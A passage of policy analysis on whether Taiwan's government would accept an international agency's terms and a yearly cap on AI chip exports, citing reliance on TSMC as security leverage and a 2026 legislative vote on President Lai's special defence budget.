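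Taipei might refuse even if the agency met its conditions on names, secrecy and the nationality of inspectors. Many people in Taiwan believe that the world's dependence on TSMC gives other governments a reason to protect the island. A yearly cap on AI chips, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would limit both that dependence and one of Taiwan's most valuable exports.

Lai would need the approval of the legislature, which has already resisted him on security. Davenport reports that in May 2026 it approved $25 billion of the nearly $40 billion he had requested for a special defence budget.
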